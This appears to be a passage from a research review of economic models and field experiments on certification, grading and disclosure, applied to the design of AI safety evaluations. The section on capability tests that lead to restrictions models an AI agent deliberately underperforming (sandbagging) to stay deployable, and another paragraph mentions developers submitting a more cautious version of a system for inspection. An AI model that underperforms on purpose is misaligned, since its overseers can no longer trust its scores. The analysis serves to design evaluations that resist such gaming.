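An evaluator that sells certificates has its own reasons to withhold information. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that a monopoly certifier may earn the most by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimum standard, and that it can still capture much of the value.

In the four-developer example, the certifier could give the same certificate to anyone who pays 1.5. If users assume that an uncertified system is at 1, all four developers buy the certificate, sell their systems for 2.5 each and keep 1 each after the fee. The certifier collects 6 and tells users nothing. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

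Quality is fixed in that example. If developers choose their quality, an empty certificate gives them no reason to invest, which leaves the certifier with little value to capture. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, found that a certifier then raises quality, but not to the level that fully informed buyers would produce. The certifier can achieve its best outcome through many disclosure policies, from full to partial and noisy.

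*Informational opacity and honest certification* (Pollrich and Wagner, 2013) presents a model that shows why quality stays too low. Suppose a safe system is worth 1 to users and an unsafe one is worth nothing, and a developer pays *e*²/2 to make its system safe with probability *e*. If users could see whether a system was safe, the developer would choose *e* = 1. Because they can't, a certifier tests systems accurately for a fee of *f*, which only developers with safe systems are willing to pay. A safe system now earns its developer 1 − *f*, so the developer chooses *e* = 1 − *f*. The certifier's expected income, *f*(1 − *f*), is highest when the fee is 0.5, and at that fee only half of systems are safe. The fee works like a tax on safety, and a publicly funded evaluator could avoid charging it.

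In these models, sellers know their own quality by the time they seek a certificate, but AI developers often don't know everything their systems might do. In *Informative Certification*, Celik and Strausz (2026) study sellers with partial knowledge and a monopoly certifier that can get them to reveal what they know and run tests that produce new information. The certifier profits most by revealing everything the sellers already know but restricting the new information.

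In one of their examples, the certifier runs no tests at all. It sells an empty certificate at any price between 0 and 1, and buyers can see what each seller paid. A seller that believes its product has an 80% chance of being high quality pays 0.64, and one that believes the chance is 50% pays 0.25. Buyers infer the seller's belief from the certificate's price and pay the same amount for the product, so no seller gains by choosing a different price.

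Testing would be less profitable even if it cost nothing to run. Better sellers expect to do well on an informative test, so they would be tempted to buy the version meant for weaker sellers, and the certifier would have to lower its prices to stop them. When information is valuable enough, however, the certifier gives the best sellers a fully accurate test. The example is fragile because sellers are only just willing to reveal what they know, but it suggests that a commercial monopoly would have too little reason to look for hazards that developers haven't found themselves.

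### Coarse grades that attract more developers

Even an evaluator that only wants to inform users may do better by withholding detail. Harbaugh and Rasmusen, in *Coarse Grades*, assume that each firm knows its quality and that certification costs it time and trouble. In their main example, quality is fixed and spread evenly from 0 to 1. With a cost of 0.4, their formulas give these results:

| Policy | Share of firms certified | Mean squared error of users' estimates |
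|---|---|---|
| No certification | 0% | 0.083 |
| Exact scores | 20% | 0.043 |
| Pass/fail mark at 0.5 | 50% | 0.021 |
| Pass from 0.4, with exact scores from 0.8 | 60% | 0.011 |

With exact scores, a firm at 0.6 would keep 0.2 after paying for certification. It earns 0.4 if it stays uncertified, because users can't tell it from the other firms below 0.8. With a pass/fail mark, users value it at 0.75, the average for all passing firms, so it keeps 0.35 after paying for certification, while an uncertified firm earns only 0.25. Users can't see the differences between good firms from a pass, but they learn more overall because more firms take part.

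Harbaugh and Rasmusen call the last policy in the table an honours scheme. They prove that the most informative policy is always either an honours scheme or a simple pass/fail mark. Pass/fail can be the more informative of the two if weak firms are the most common and certification is expensive.

This reason for coarse grades disappears if the law or a large customer makes a test mandatory. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only five of 174 voluntary eco-labels gave exact or finely divided grades, while all five mandatory labels did. That fits the theory, though five mandatory labels are too few to rule out other explanations.

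### When developers choose the test

A developer may also be able to choose an easy test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies a seller who doesn't yet know its product's quality, chooses a test in private and discloses the result only if it helps. Any test may fail to produce a usable result, so a silent seller can always claim that it didn't get one.

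Suppose safety is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and half of all tests produce no usable result. If users expect developers to take a pass/fail test with a pass mark of 0.6, they pay about 0.43 for a system whose developer stays silent. A developer could then secretly take a test with a pass mark of 0.5 instead. Its system would be more likely to pass, and even a system that only just passed would be worth more than 0.43. Developers therefore keep choosing easier tests until the pass mark equals the price users pay when a developer stays silent, which happens at about 0.41.

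Users would learn the most from a pass mark of about 0.62. At 0.41, a system that barely passes is worth the same as a silent one, but passing places it in a group whose average safety is 0.71. At 0.62, a system that barely passes is midway between the average of the systems that pass and the average of the rest. A regulator could therefore inform users better by setting a higher minimum standard. If testing is costly, the higher standard also saves money because fewer developers take the test.

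In this model, developers have no reason to choose a more detailed test. Dividing the passing results into finer grades doesn't change what a developer gets by disclosing nothing, so if a simple test is cheaper or more likely to produce a result, developers choose pass/fail. But DeMarzo and colleagues also show that sellers who privately have good news may choose harder tests to set themselves apart. A developer's choice of an unusually demanding test can therefore be informative in itself.

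In Asseyer and Weksler's model, a regulator designs the test and a commercial certifier sets the fee. The certifier charges so much for a very precise test that only some sellers buy it. The regulator can get more information to the market with a less precise test that lumps poor results together and reports good ones exactly, because the certifier then sells it to all sellers, who disclose every result. This is another case of lower censorship, but its purpose here is to keep the fee down, so an evaluator that tests for free doesn't need it.

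### How a long record affects effort

A developer that returns for many tests also builds a reputation. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom, 1999) studies the incentives this creates, which economists call career concerns. In the model, a manager works hard now to look more able later. Each result is the sum of ability, effort and noise, and neither the manager nor the employers know the manager's ability at first. Employers pay in advance, based on earlier results.

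To apply this to a developer, suppose users are initially as uncertain about its ability as they are about the noise in one result. After *t* results, each result then has a weight of 1/(*t* + 1) in what they pay. If the developer values income in the next round at *β* times income today, extra effort in round *t* earns

*β*/(*t* + 1) + *β*²/(*t* + 2) + *β*³/(*t* + 3) + …

If effort *a* costs *a*²/2, the developer chooses an effort equal to this sum. The efficient level is 1. With a *β* of 0.9, effort changes as follows:

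| Round | Weight of the latest result in the next price | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.56 |
| 5 | 17% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.53 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.32 |

A new developer works too hard, and an established one works too little because another result barely changes what users think of it. Users correctly predict the effort at every stage and subtract it when judging ability, so a developer that did less than they expected would look less able than it is.

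Effort lasts if ability keeps changing, because users then have something new to learn. Effort settles at 0.71 if the variance of the change in ability each round is a tenth of the variance of the noise in a result, and at 0.46 if it is a hundredth. Frontier developers replace their models often, which probably keeps their reputations uncertain for longer. The risk of coasting is greatest for a company with stable staff and methods and a long record of accurate results.

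### Expiry dates and old results

Letting old results expire can keep recent ones important. In the same example, with fixed ability, suppose the evaluator publishes only the average of the last four results. Each result then has a weight of one fifth in four successive prices, and effort settles at 0.62. From the eighth round onwards, this is more effort than a full record produces. If results expire after one round, effort settles at only 0.45, because each result affects only one price.

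The drawback is that users have less evidence about ability. The policy also fails if they can look up the expired results, and anything an evaluator has published is likely to remain online. A certificate that lapses when the developer changes the system may be more practical. Users then learn something from the retest that they couldn't have learned from the old results. Repeatedly retesting a developer whose ability doesn't change has the opposite effect, since users become certain of that ability sooner.

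Hörner and Lambert (2020), in *Motivational Ratings*, study how an evaluator should combine old and new results to produce the most effort. The best rating adds the evaluator's estimate of current ability to a weighted sum of past results, with weights that fade at the rate the rated person discounts the future. The rating should therefore change slowly for a patient developer, which values long-lasting rewards, and quickly for an impatient one. Good results from the past should sometimes count against the developer.

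A three-round example shows why. Suppose ability is fixed, and users' uncertainty about it is ten times as large as the noise in a result. Users see the first result before round 2, but before round 3 they see only a rating that combines the first two results. Effort *a* again costs *a*²/2. The table shows total effort over the first two rounds.

| Rating before round 3 | Patient developer (*β* = 1) | Impatient developer (*β* = 0.5) |
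|---|---|---|
| Sum of both results | 1.86 | 0.81 |
| Latest result only | 1.82 | 0.91 |
| Latest result minus half the earlier one | 1.58 | 0.95 |

Ability affects both results, so subtracting part of the earlier result from the later one removes some of ability's influence and leaves a rating that depends more on recent effort. The developer works harder in round 2 but has less reason to do well in round 1, because a good result will later count against it. An impatient developer cares less about that penalty.

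A safety evaluator should be wary of ratings that penalize past success, because a developer could postpone a repair to show more improvement in its next result, leaving users exposed in the meantime. The theory does support giving recent results more weight when a developer is under pressure to raise money quickly, provided the evaluator commits to the weights in advance.

Hörner and Lambert also warn against publishing one measure that depends only on a developer's past effort and another that depends only on its ability. Users who pay in advance will look only at the ability measure to predict the developer's future performance, so effort no longer increases what the developer earns. A single score that combines the two restores the incentive. Separate reports on a developer's safety work have this problem if the work benefits only past systems. If it also makes the next system safer,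 users have a reason to pay for it.

### Who pays the evaluator

The way evaluators earn money can put their own reputations at risk. According to *Seller paid Ratings* (2022), the three largest credit rating agencies get around 90% of their revenue from the issuers whose products they rate. The paper points out a puzzle: investors know who pays for the ratings, so they should be able to correct for any inflation.

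In rating shopping, an issuer consults several agencies and publishes only the most favourable result. Luck inflates that result, as it does the best of repeated attempts at a single test. Users who don't know how many ratings the issuer obtained can't reliably tell how much to subtract.

Shopping also changes the effect of competition. Lizzeri found that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. But *Motivational and informational financial ratings* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2025) cites work by Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) in which competition between agencies can reduce efficiency because it encourages shopping. More AI evaluators would therefore do more good if developers had to disclose every assessment they commissioned. Another remedy is to stop developers from choosing and paying their own assessors, as researchers did with pollution auditors in a field trial in Gujarat.

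Making users pay instead would reduce the conflict of interest, but it could weaken incentives. Chaigneau and Sahuguet compare ratings sold to investors with ratings sold to the firm. Investors anticipate how hard managers will work, so they pay only for information about the firm's underlying type. A firm's insiders will pay for a rating that also reflects effort, because it lets them commit to working harder, which raises the price of their shares. In this model, the firm-paid rating produces more effort, even though investors learn less from it.

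That result assumes an honest agency and investors who want a trading advantage. A hospital buying a chatbot has different needs and may value evidence of careful work. Still, a group of buyers that funded its own tests could pay for comparisons between today's systems and neglect tests that would motivate developers to build better systems.

### Bribes and noisy certificates

A certifier that depends on developers' fees may sell them false certificates. Pollrich and Wagner call this "capture" and show that a noisier disclosure policy can make it less tempting.

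In the earlier example based on their model, the certifier charged 0.5 for an accurate certificate and earned 0.25 per period on average. A developer whose system turned out unsafe would pay a bribe of up to 1 to have it certified as safe. If users later found out, they would never trust the certifier again. The certifier therefore stays honest only if its future income is worth at least 1 today.

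Now suppose the certifier charges every developer a fee of 0.25. It gives a top certificate to two thirds of safe systems, chosen at random, and a lower certificate to all other systems, safe or unsafe. A quarter of the systems with the lower certificate are safe, so that certificate is worth 0.25 to users. Every developer pays the fee, the certifier still earns 0.25 per period, and half of systems are still safe. But an unsafe developer now pays 0.25 even when the certifier is honest, so the certifier gains only 0.75 more by taking a bribe of 1.

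If the certifier values next period's income at 78% of today's, its future income is worth about 0.89, which is enough to keep it honest under the noisy policy but not under the accurate one. A more patient certifier would be honest under either. Pollrich and Wagner conclude that banning imprecise certificates could make honest certification collapse in industries where a good reputation earns certifiers little.

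The argument relies on the model's assumption that users always discover false certificates, but an AI system may cause severe harm so rarely that discovery takes years. If only one false certificate in ten came to light, the certifier's future income would have to be ten times as large to deter the same bribe. The noisy policy would also deny a third of safe systems the top certificate, and outsiders would struggle to check that the certifier had chosen those systems at random. For AI safety, independent audits and public funding seem better protection than deliberate noise, although a new commercial evaluator may have access to neither.

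### When a high score leads to restrictions

In all these models, a developer wants its system to score well. The incentive reverses if a test measures dangerous capabilities and a high score leads to tighter restrictions. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian 2026, revised October 2026) analyses this case. In its model, the AI agent decides how well to perform, but the same calculation applies to a developer that deliberately weakens its system before a test.

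The agent has a capability of *η* and chooses a performance *a*, which can't exceed *η*. Holding back costs it (*η* − *a*)²/2. The evaluator measures *a* exactly and publishes the score with probability *ω*. Each point of a published score lowers the chance of later deployment by *ν*, and the agent values deployment at *B* and discounts the future by *δ*. Unless the constraint that performance can't be negative binds, the agent chooses

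*a* = *η* − *δBων*

Suppose the agent has a capability of 5, values deployment at 20 and doesn't discount the future. Suppose also that each point in a published score lowers its chance of deployment by ten percentage points. The agent then scores 5 if the evaluator never publishes, 4 if the evaluator publishes half the time and 3 if the evaluator always publishes. The more often the evaluator publishes, the more the scores understate what the agent can do.

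An evaluator that knew *B* could add the missing points back. In practice, some developers have more to lose from restrictions than others, so two systems with the same score could have very different capabilities.

Keeping scores from the public wouldn't remove developers' incentive to make their models underperform if a regulator still restricted models with high scores. An evaluator could make underperformance harder by training the model on the task before testing it, as in the tune-before-test policy. A regulator could also rely partly on evidence that is harder to suppress, such as the computing power used in training. Or it could let developers avoid a restriction by proving that their safeguards work, so that a high capability score would no longer automatically prevent deployment and developers would have a reason to invest in safeguards.

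## Experiments on disclosure, auditing and retakes

Researchers have tested some of these predictions by changing the rules for factories, city governments and students. None of the participants were AI developers, who have far more money at stake and deal with the same evaluators year after year. The results are therefore better evidence of an incentive's direction than of its strength.

### Auditors that the factory doesn't choose

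The Indian state of Gujarat requires highly polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions in three seasons a year. Each factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest as in credit ratings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed this system for two years in a randomly chosen half of 473 factories.

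Each factory in the treatment group had to use an auditor picked at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Auditors under the old system often invented their results. For airborne particles, they reported that 73% of factories were just within the legal limit, at 75% to 100% of it. In repeat measurements, only 19% of factories were in that range and 59% were over the limit. Factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, which was less than proper measurements usually cost.

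The table shows the effects of the reform. The confidence intervals follow from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | −23.4 percentage points | −31 to −16 |
| Pollution (standard deviations) | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.02 |
| Pollution, with the top 1% of readings capped | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.00 |
| Readings truly within the limit | +2.7 percentage points | −2.6 to 8.0 |

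The reform eliminated about four fifths of the false reports. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The evidence on pollution is weaker, because about half of the estimated reduction depends on a few extremely high readings. Duflo and colleagues argue that these readings are genuine, since they came from factories with a history of violations.

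Pollution fell mainly at the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Factories seem to have responded more to the penalties they expected than to the official standard. This is a reason for AI evaluators to report how severe a failure is, as long as someone will respond differently to more severe failures.

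The trial can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every treatment factory got the whole package. Reported pollution in the treatment group rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomize its timing. An AI evaluator that copied only the central payment would be relying on a measure the trial didn't test alone. Repeat checks should be easier in AI, because a second evaluator can test the same version of a model, whereas a factory's emissions change from week to week.

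*Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (3ie) reports that the regulator acted on the recommendation to assign auditors at random for a fixed fee. But accurate information may achieve little if the regulator doesn't use it. *Monitoring Industrial Pollution in India* (Sudarshan, 2023) describes a later trial that began with 373 factories in Surat, Gujarat. Monitors in the chimneys sent the regulator continuous readings, but emissions did not differ between the treatment and control groups, possibly because the regulator had no set procedure for acting on the data.

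### How people interpret silence

If the unravelling argument is right, people will treat silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in a laboratory game (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021). A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then chose an action.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Withholding would have gained them nothing if receivers had assumed the worst about undisclosed information, but many receivers were not sceptical enough unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld correlated closely with how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. This suggests, but does not prove, that senders knew they could benefit from withholding.

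Buyers of AI systems seldom learn what result a developer withheld, so they rarely get such feedback. An evaluator could provide it by publishing every withheld result after a fixed delay, which would show buyers what kinds of results developers usually withhold. A large company can also refuse to buy until it sees the missing result. The experiment is probably a better guide to the behaviour of consumers and small firms, who can't demand it.

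### Ratings for factories and cities

A trial in the Indian state of Maharashtra could help separate the effects of public disclosure and private feedback. In June 2017, the state's environmental regulator began giving large factories star ratings for their air pollution. EPIC India's *Information Disclosure to Improve Environmental Regulation* describes how the regulator added factories to the scheme in random order, leaving the others as a control group. In the design registered in AEA RCT Registry's *Clearing the Air* (2017), the regulator would first publish the ratings of 79 factories, send another 40 their ratings privately, and keep 79 as controls.

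J-PAL's *Increasing the Transparency of Environmental Regulation in India* lists the results as forthcoming, so the trial doesn't yet show whether private ratings reduce pollution as much as public ones. If they do, factories would seem to need information more than outside pressure. If only public ratings work, their effect would have to come from how other people respond.

The first phase was also too small to detect a modest effect. With 79 factories in each group and one measurement per factory, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, more than twice the effect on pollution in Gujarat. J-PAL describes a larger sample of 700 factories, about half of them with public ratings, which could detect a difference of about 0.21. Comparing the 40 privately rated factories with the 79 controls could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.54 or larger,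 so we may learn much less from the trial about private feedback than about publication.

*Transparency by Chinese cities reduces pollution violations and improves air quality* (Liu, Buntaine and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that rated city governments on their openness rather than their pollution. The researchers matched 50 cities in pairs and rated each city on how much of the legally required information about pollution and inspections it published. They randomly chose one city from each pair, made its rating public, and kept the other 25 ratings secret.

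Public ratings raised the openness score by about seven points out of 100 in the first year (*p* < 0.01), and the effect continued into the second year (*p* = 0.06). Over the following years, high-polluting firms in the rated cities had 37% fewer violations than similar firms in the control cities. Local governments carried out about 90% more inspections, and fine-particle pollution was 9.6% lower.

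These effects are large for a seven-point gain in openness. City officials may have responded to the prospect of scrutiny as well as to the information they published. The researchers also chose cities they expected to respond to a rating, so the average city might have improved less. The researchers attribute the results partly to the public and higher levels of government wanting to hold cities accountable.

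When an AI evaluator can't test systems itself, it could similarly grade developers on whether they publish safety results as promised. This would reward openness directly, but would make systems safer only if buyers or regulators acted on the results.

### Second chances

The theory of retakes predicts that people will usually prepare less for a first attempt if they may get a second. Nijenkamp, Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Do Resit Exams Promote Lower Investments of Study Time?*, tested this with 50 psychology students who bought imaginary study time for simulated exams. Each unit of time cost one cent, a pass earned ten cents, and a graph showed the chance of passing for every amount of study. Each student completed 180 rounds with a possible resit and 180 without, in alternating blocks.

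Students bought an average of 6.22 units of study time when they had one attempt and 5.22 for the first attempt when they had two. The 16% fall was close to the 20% that the researchers' model predicted. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the means and standard deviations, is about 0.8 to 1.2 units. Students who did better on a test of reflective thinking reduced their study time more, so a developer that plans carefully might respond more strongly than the average student.

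The reduction was smaller when students weren't sure of getting a resit, or could take one only if their first grade reached a minimum set below the pass mark. An AI evaluator could copy the second rule by offering a quick retest only to systems that come close to passing, though developers of worse systems would still need a later chance to retest.

Nijenkamp, Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2018) found in *Controlling the Resit Effect by Means of Investment Depreciation* that the reduction in preparation for the first test also shrank when students lost half or all of their first investment before the resit. Developers might similarly prepare more for the first test if they expected to redo much of their safety work for a later model.

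The effect did not appear when students had to do real studying. Nijenkamp, Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Second Chances in Learning*, gave 46 students up to five minutes to learn 20 pairs of made-up words for each test. Students could earn more by passing after less study. They averaged 175 seconds of study before the first attempt when a resit was available and 181 seconds when it wasn't. The data were only about 1.7 times as likely if a resit didn't reduce study time as if it did, so this experiment alone is inconclusive. A second experiment that showed students their chance of passing didn't produce the effect either.

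The researchers concluded from further work that a resit mainly affects how people plan their study time in advance. In a survey about real exams, students said they would have studied more without a resit, but such answers are weaker evidence than a change in behaviour. AI developers usually set budgets and assign staff well before a test, so the experiment in which students planned their study time may be the closer comparison. But every student in that experiment saw the same accurate graph of the chance of passing, so it can't show how developers act when they have to guess their chances, or test Bertola's prediction that extra attempts make the weakest candidates prepare more.

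A study by Grabe, which Nijenkamp and colleagues describe in their 2016 paper, used real course tests with 45 questions:

| Rule | Students | Average score on first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 88 | 33.6 |
| Three attempts, best score counts | 96 | 31.3 |
| Three attempts, last score counts | 87 | 32.4 |

Students who had three attempts and whose best score counted did 2.3 points worse on the first attempt than students with only one attempt (95% confidence interval about 0.7 to 3.9). When the last score counted instead, the difference was 1.2 points and could have been due to chance. Counting the last score makes a retake risky, which should encourage people to prepare for the first attempt. However, the difference between the two groups with three attempts could also have been due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that counting the last score works better than counting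 the best.

### Inspections without notice

Evaluators also have to decide whether to announce when they will test. In Gujarat, factories in both groups knew when the auditors were coming, so a factory could run its pollution controls that day and switch them off afterwards. Even an honest auditor would then report less pollution than the factory usually emits. Sudarshan suggests that such audits are best seen as measuring factories on their best behaviour.

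A Danish trial of hospital inspections tested more directly whether notice matters. In *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*, Ehlers and colleagues found that unannounced inspections were no better than announced ones at detecting quality problems. Hospitals may be unable to hide most problems even with notice, or the possibility of a surprise visit may have led them to fix problems beforehand, leaving fewer for unannounced inspections to find. The trial didn't examine whether surprise visits changed hospitals' safety culture, so it doesn't show whether they lead hospitals to make more effort.

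An AI developer may find it easier than a hospital does to prepare for a scheduled inspection, because it can submit a more cautious version of its system than the one it sells. An evaluator could check for this by also testing the system through an ordinary customer account, without telling the developer when.

### Testing disclosure policies on AI developers

The rating experiments in India and China compare having public ratings with having none. They don't compare a pass/fail mark with finer grades, so they can't test the theory that coarse grades sometimes produce more effort than exact scores.

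An AI evaluator could run that comparison itself. There are too few frontier developers to randomize by company, but the evaluator could randomize by hazard within each company. For one developer, it might publish exact scores on fraud and a pass/fail mark on medical advice, and do the reverse for another. Ten developers and twelve hazards would give it 120 combinations to compare. It would announce the policies before developers began work on their next models, then measure improvement with a separate hidden test so that gaming the published test wouldn't count as progress.

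Developers might move staff from hazards where the disclosure policy gives them a weak incentive to hazards where it gives them a strong one. The more motivating policy would then look more effective than it would be if it applied to every hazard. The evaluator could estimate the size of this effect by also randomizing how many of each developer's hazards got exact scores. If scores on a hazard fell when more of the developer's other hazards had the more motivating policy, some of the apparent gain would have come from moving effort between hazards.

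## Observation: grades and ratings in other industries

Graders in other industries have changed their rules many times, though not as experiments. When a change affects some firms or places more than others, researchers can compare the more and less affected groups, much as they would in a trial. The comparison works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the change, and the best-known study of public grades shows how that assumption can fail.

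### Restaurant hygiene cards in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county began issuing a grade card after every hygiene inspection. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Restaurants that scored below 70 got a card showing their exact score. Some cities required restaurants to post the card in the window, while others let them choose, at least for a few months.

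Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, reported three effects:

- Inspection scores rose by 4.4 points (5.3%) where posting was compulsory and by 3.25 points where it was voluntary.
- With compulsory posting, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's score had made no difference to its revenue.
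- Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

The higher scores alone don't show that kitchens became cleaner. After the cards were introduced, the number of restaurants scoring exactly 90, the minimum for an A, jumped. Restaurants may have stopped improving once they reached an A, but Jin and Leslie thought it more likely that inspectors were overlooking a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. The evidence that kitchens became cleaner therefore came mainly from the hospital data.

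Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined those data, extending the hospital records from five years to 26 and adding laboratory-confirmed illnesses. The longer series showed that a large salmonella outbreak, apparently caused mainly by one egg ranch, had struck southern California in the mid-1990s and was already fading when the cards appeared. In 1998, the salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants.

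They then applied the original method to the other southern counties as if those counties had just introduced grades. This gave an estimated 24% fall in admissions there, nearly the same as the 27% for Los Angeles in their version of the data. When they used southern California as the comparison group and allowed separate trends for foodborne and other digestive illnesses, the estimated effect of compulsory grades was zero. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from an 18% fall to a 22% rise. The data are therefore evidence against a 20% fall but are consistent with a smaller one. A smaller fall would be hard to detect because Los Angeles hospitals admitted only about 300 to 430 such patients a year in the original data.

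Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions did fall markedly compared with central and northern California, but conceded that the difference from the rest of southern California was insignificant. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, question whether one county's cards could have had such a large and immediate effect across the region. The outbreak is the better explanation, since illness began to fall before the county issued any cards.

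Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so there is still good evidence that customers responded to the cards. Customers responded less to missing cards. Where posting was voluntary, the change in revenue at restaurants with a B or C did not differ significantly from the change at those with an A. Jin and Leslie suggest that customers took a missing card to mean the inspector hadn't come yet. This matches Dye's explanation of why a seller with a bad result can protect itself by staying silent.

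Evidence from other cities is mixed. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports that 35% more restaurants earned an A in the three years after New York introduced grades than in the three years before. But lenient grading can also produce more A grades. The Transparency Policy Project cites research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent inspectors in New York.

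According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, posting San Francisco restaurants' hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. A special alert used only for the low scorers reduced it by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to get a second alert.

Grades don't always affect buyers' choices this much. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which nursing-home report cards barely affected the quality of the homes patients chose. In another, school grades affected house prices at first, but the effect faded because the grades varied so much by chance. To find out whether its own grades work, an AI evaluator should therefore track harm through a source that graders can't influence, such as incident reports, starting years before it introduces the grades.

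### A stricter badge on eBay

In September 2009, well before the change of criteria described earlier, eBay made its badge for good sellers harder to get. The old Powerseller badge depended on sales volume and favourable feedback. The new Top Rated Seller badge also set tight limits on very low ratings and on disputes with buyers. The share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10% to 4%.

*Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) compared about 400 product categories. The new rule was the same in all of them, but it disqualified fewer than 10% of badged sellers in some categories and as many as half in others. The paper measured quality by the share of all a seller's transactions that received positive feedback, so a customer who leaves no feedback lowers the seller's score. This measure separates good sellers from poor ones much better than eBay's public scores, which are nearly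 all close to 100%.

Existing sellers as a whole did not improve significantly, but those who lost the badge and regained it within three months did. In categories where the rule disqualified an extra 10% of badged sellers, this group's quality score rose by about 0.8 percentage points more over the three months before and after the change, and by 1.2 points more over the six months before and after. Sellers who lost the badge and didn't regain it within three months showed no significant change over either period.

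The theory of pass marks predicts that sellers just below a new bar will work harder to reach it, and these results fit. But they are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers identified the sellers who improved partly by whether they regained the badge, and a seller usually had to improve to do that. The theory also predicts that sellers who can't reach the bar will give up, and there was no clear sign of that. One likely reason is that buyers could still see feedback on sellers without a badge, so those sellers still benefited from good service, which they wouldn't in the simplest models.

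Prices moved largely as the theory predicts. When good sellers lose their badge, buyers have reason to think better of sellers without one. Over three months, relative prices rose by about 2.7% for sellers who had never had the badge and by 5.4% for those who kept it, and fell slightly for those who lost it.

These price changes should attract new sellers at both extremes of quality and discourage those in the middle. *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), the American Economic Association's summary of the published version of the study, reports that pattern. In the 2019 version, though, only the improvement among the best fifth of new sellers was statistically significant, and the decline at the bottom could have been due to chance.

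A rough estimate based on auction bids suggests that buyers gained about 2% from the stricter badge. But Hui told the association that a ride-hailing platform might do better with a lower bar, since passengers don't need a superstar driver and mainly want to avoid terrible ones. An AI evaluator worried about the weakest system on the market has the same reason to keep its bar low enough to reach. eBay's badge also brought sellers a 20% discount on fees and a better place in search results, so a safety mark without such benefits would probably produce a smaller response.

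### How Medicare builds its stars

About half of older Americans get health cover through Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers. The government rates the insurers' plans from one to five stars. It scores each plan from one to five on dozens of measures, takes a weighted average, and rounds the result to the nearest half star.

In *Quality Disclosure and Regulation*, Vatter (2022) studied how insurers respond to the government's frequent changes to the measures and weights. Nine measures had data from before they counted towards the stars. When one of these began to count, plans that did badly on it had much more to gain than plans that already did well. The two groups had followed similar trends until then. Within a year, plans that would have scored two on the new measure closed about 30% of the gap between the two-star and five-star thresholds, relative to plans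 that would have scored four. Plans that would have scored three closed about 19%.

This is some of the clearest evidence that firms work on what a grader measures. It also shows that firms' efforts depend heavily on which measures the grader chooses. Vatter estimates that overall quality was too low but that insurers invested too much in two of the five dimensions of quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask theory predicts this kind of imbalance, because consumers see only the total.

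Vatter (2025) uses a model of the market to search for a better scale. The best one found would raise total welfare by the equivalent of 3.7 monthly premiums. More than half of the gain would come from better plans, and the rest from better-informed choices. In the 2022 draft, the redesigned scale has five levels instead of the present nine. It puts all low and middling plans in the bottom level, makes finer distinctions among good ones, and changes the weights to match what consumers value. This resembles lower censorship, except that plans above the standard receive grades instead of exact scores.

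A pass/fail mark with well-chosen weights would achieve 98% of the welfare of the best scale. Choosing what to measure and where to set the standard therefore matters far more than choosing the number of grades.

Publishing exact quality would do less well than the new scale, for a reason the pass-mark models leave out. An insurer with few competitors invests too little in quality even if consumers can see everything, because it considers the customers it might gain or lose but not the benefit to those who would stay anyway. A coarse scale can penalize this by putting plans that underinvest in the bottom group. In the draft's estimates, exact information would be about 58% better than the new scale if quality never changed, but the new scale is 7% better once insurers respond. This advantage disappears when a market has about five competing insurers, so an AI evaluator has less reason to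 copy the scale where many developers sell close substitutes.

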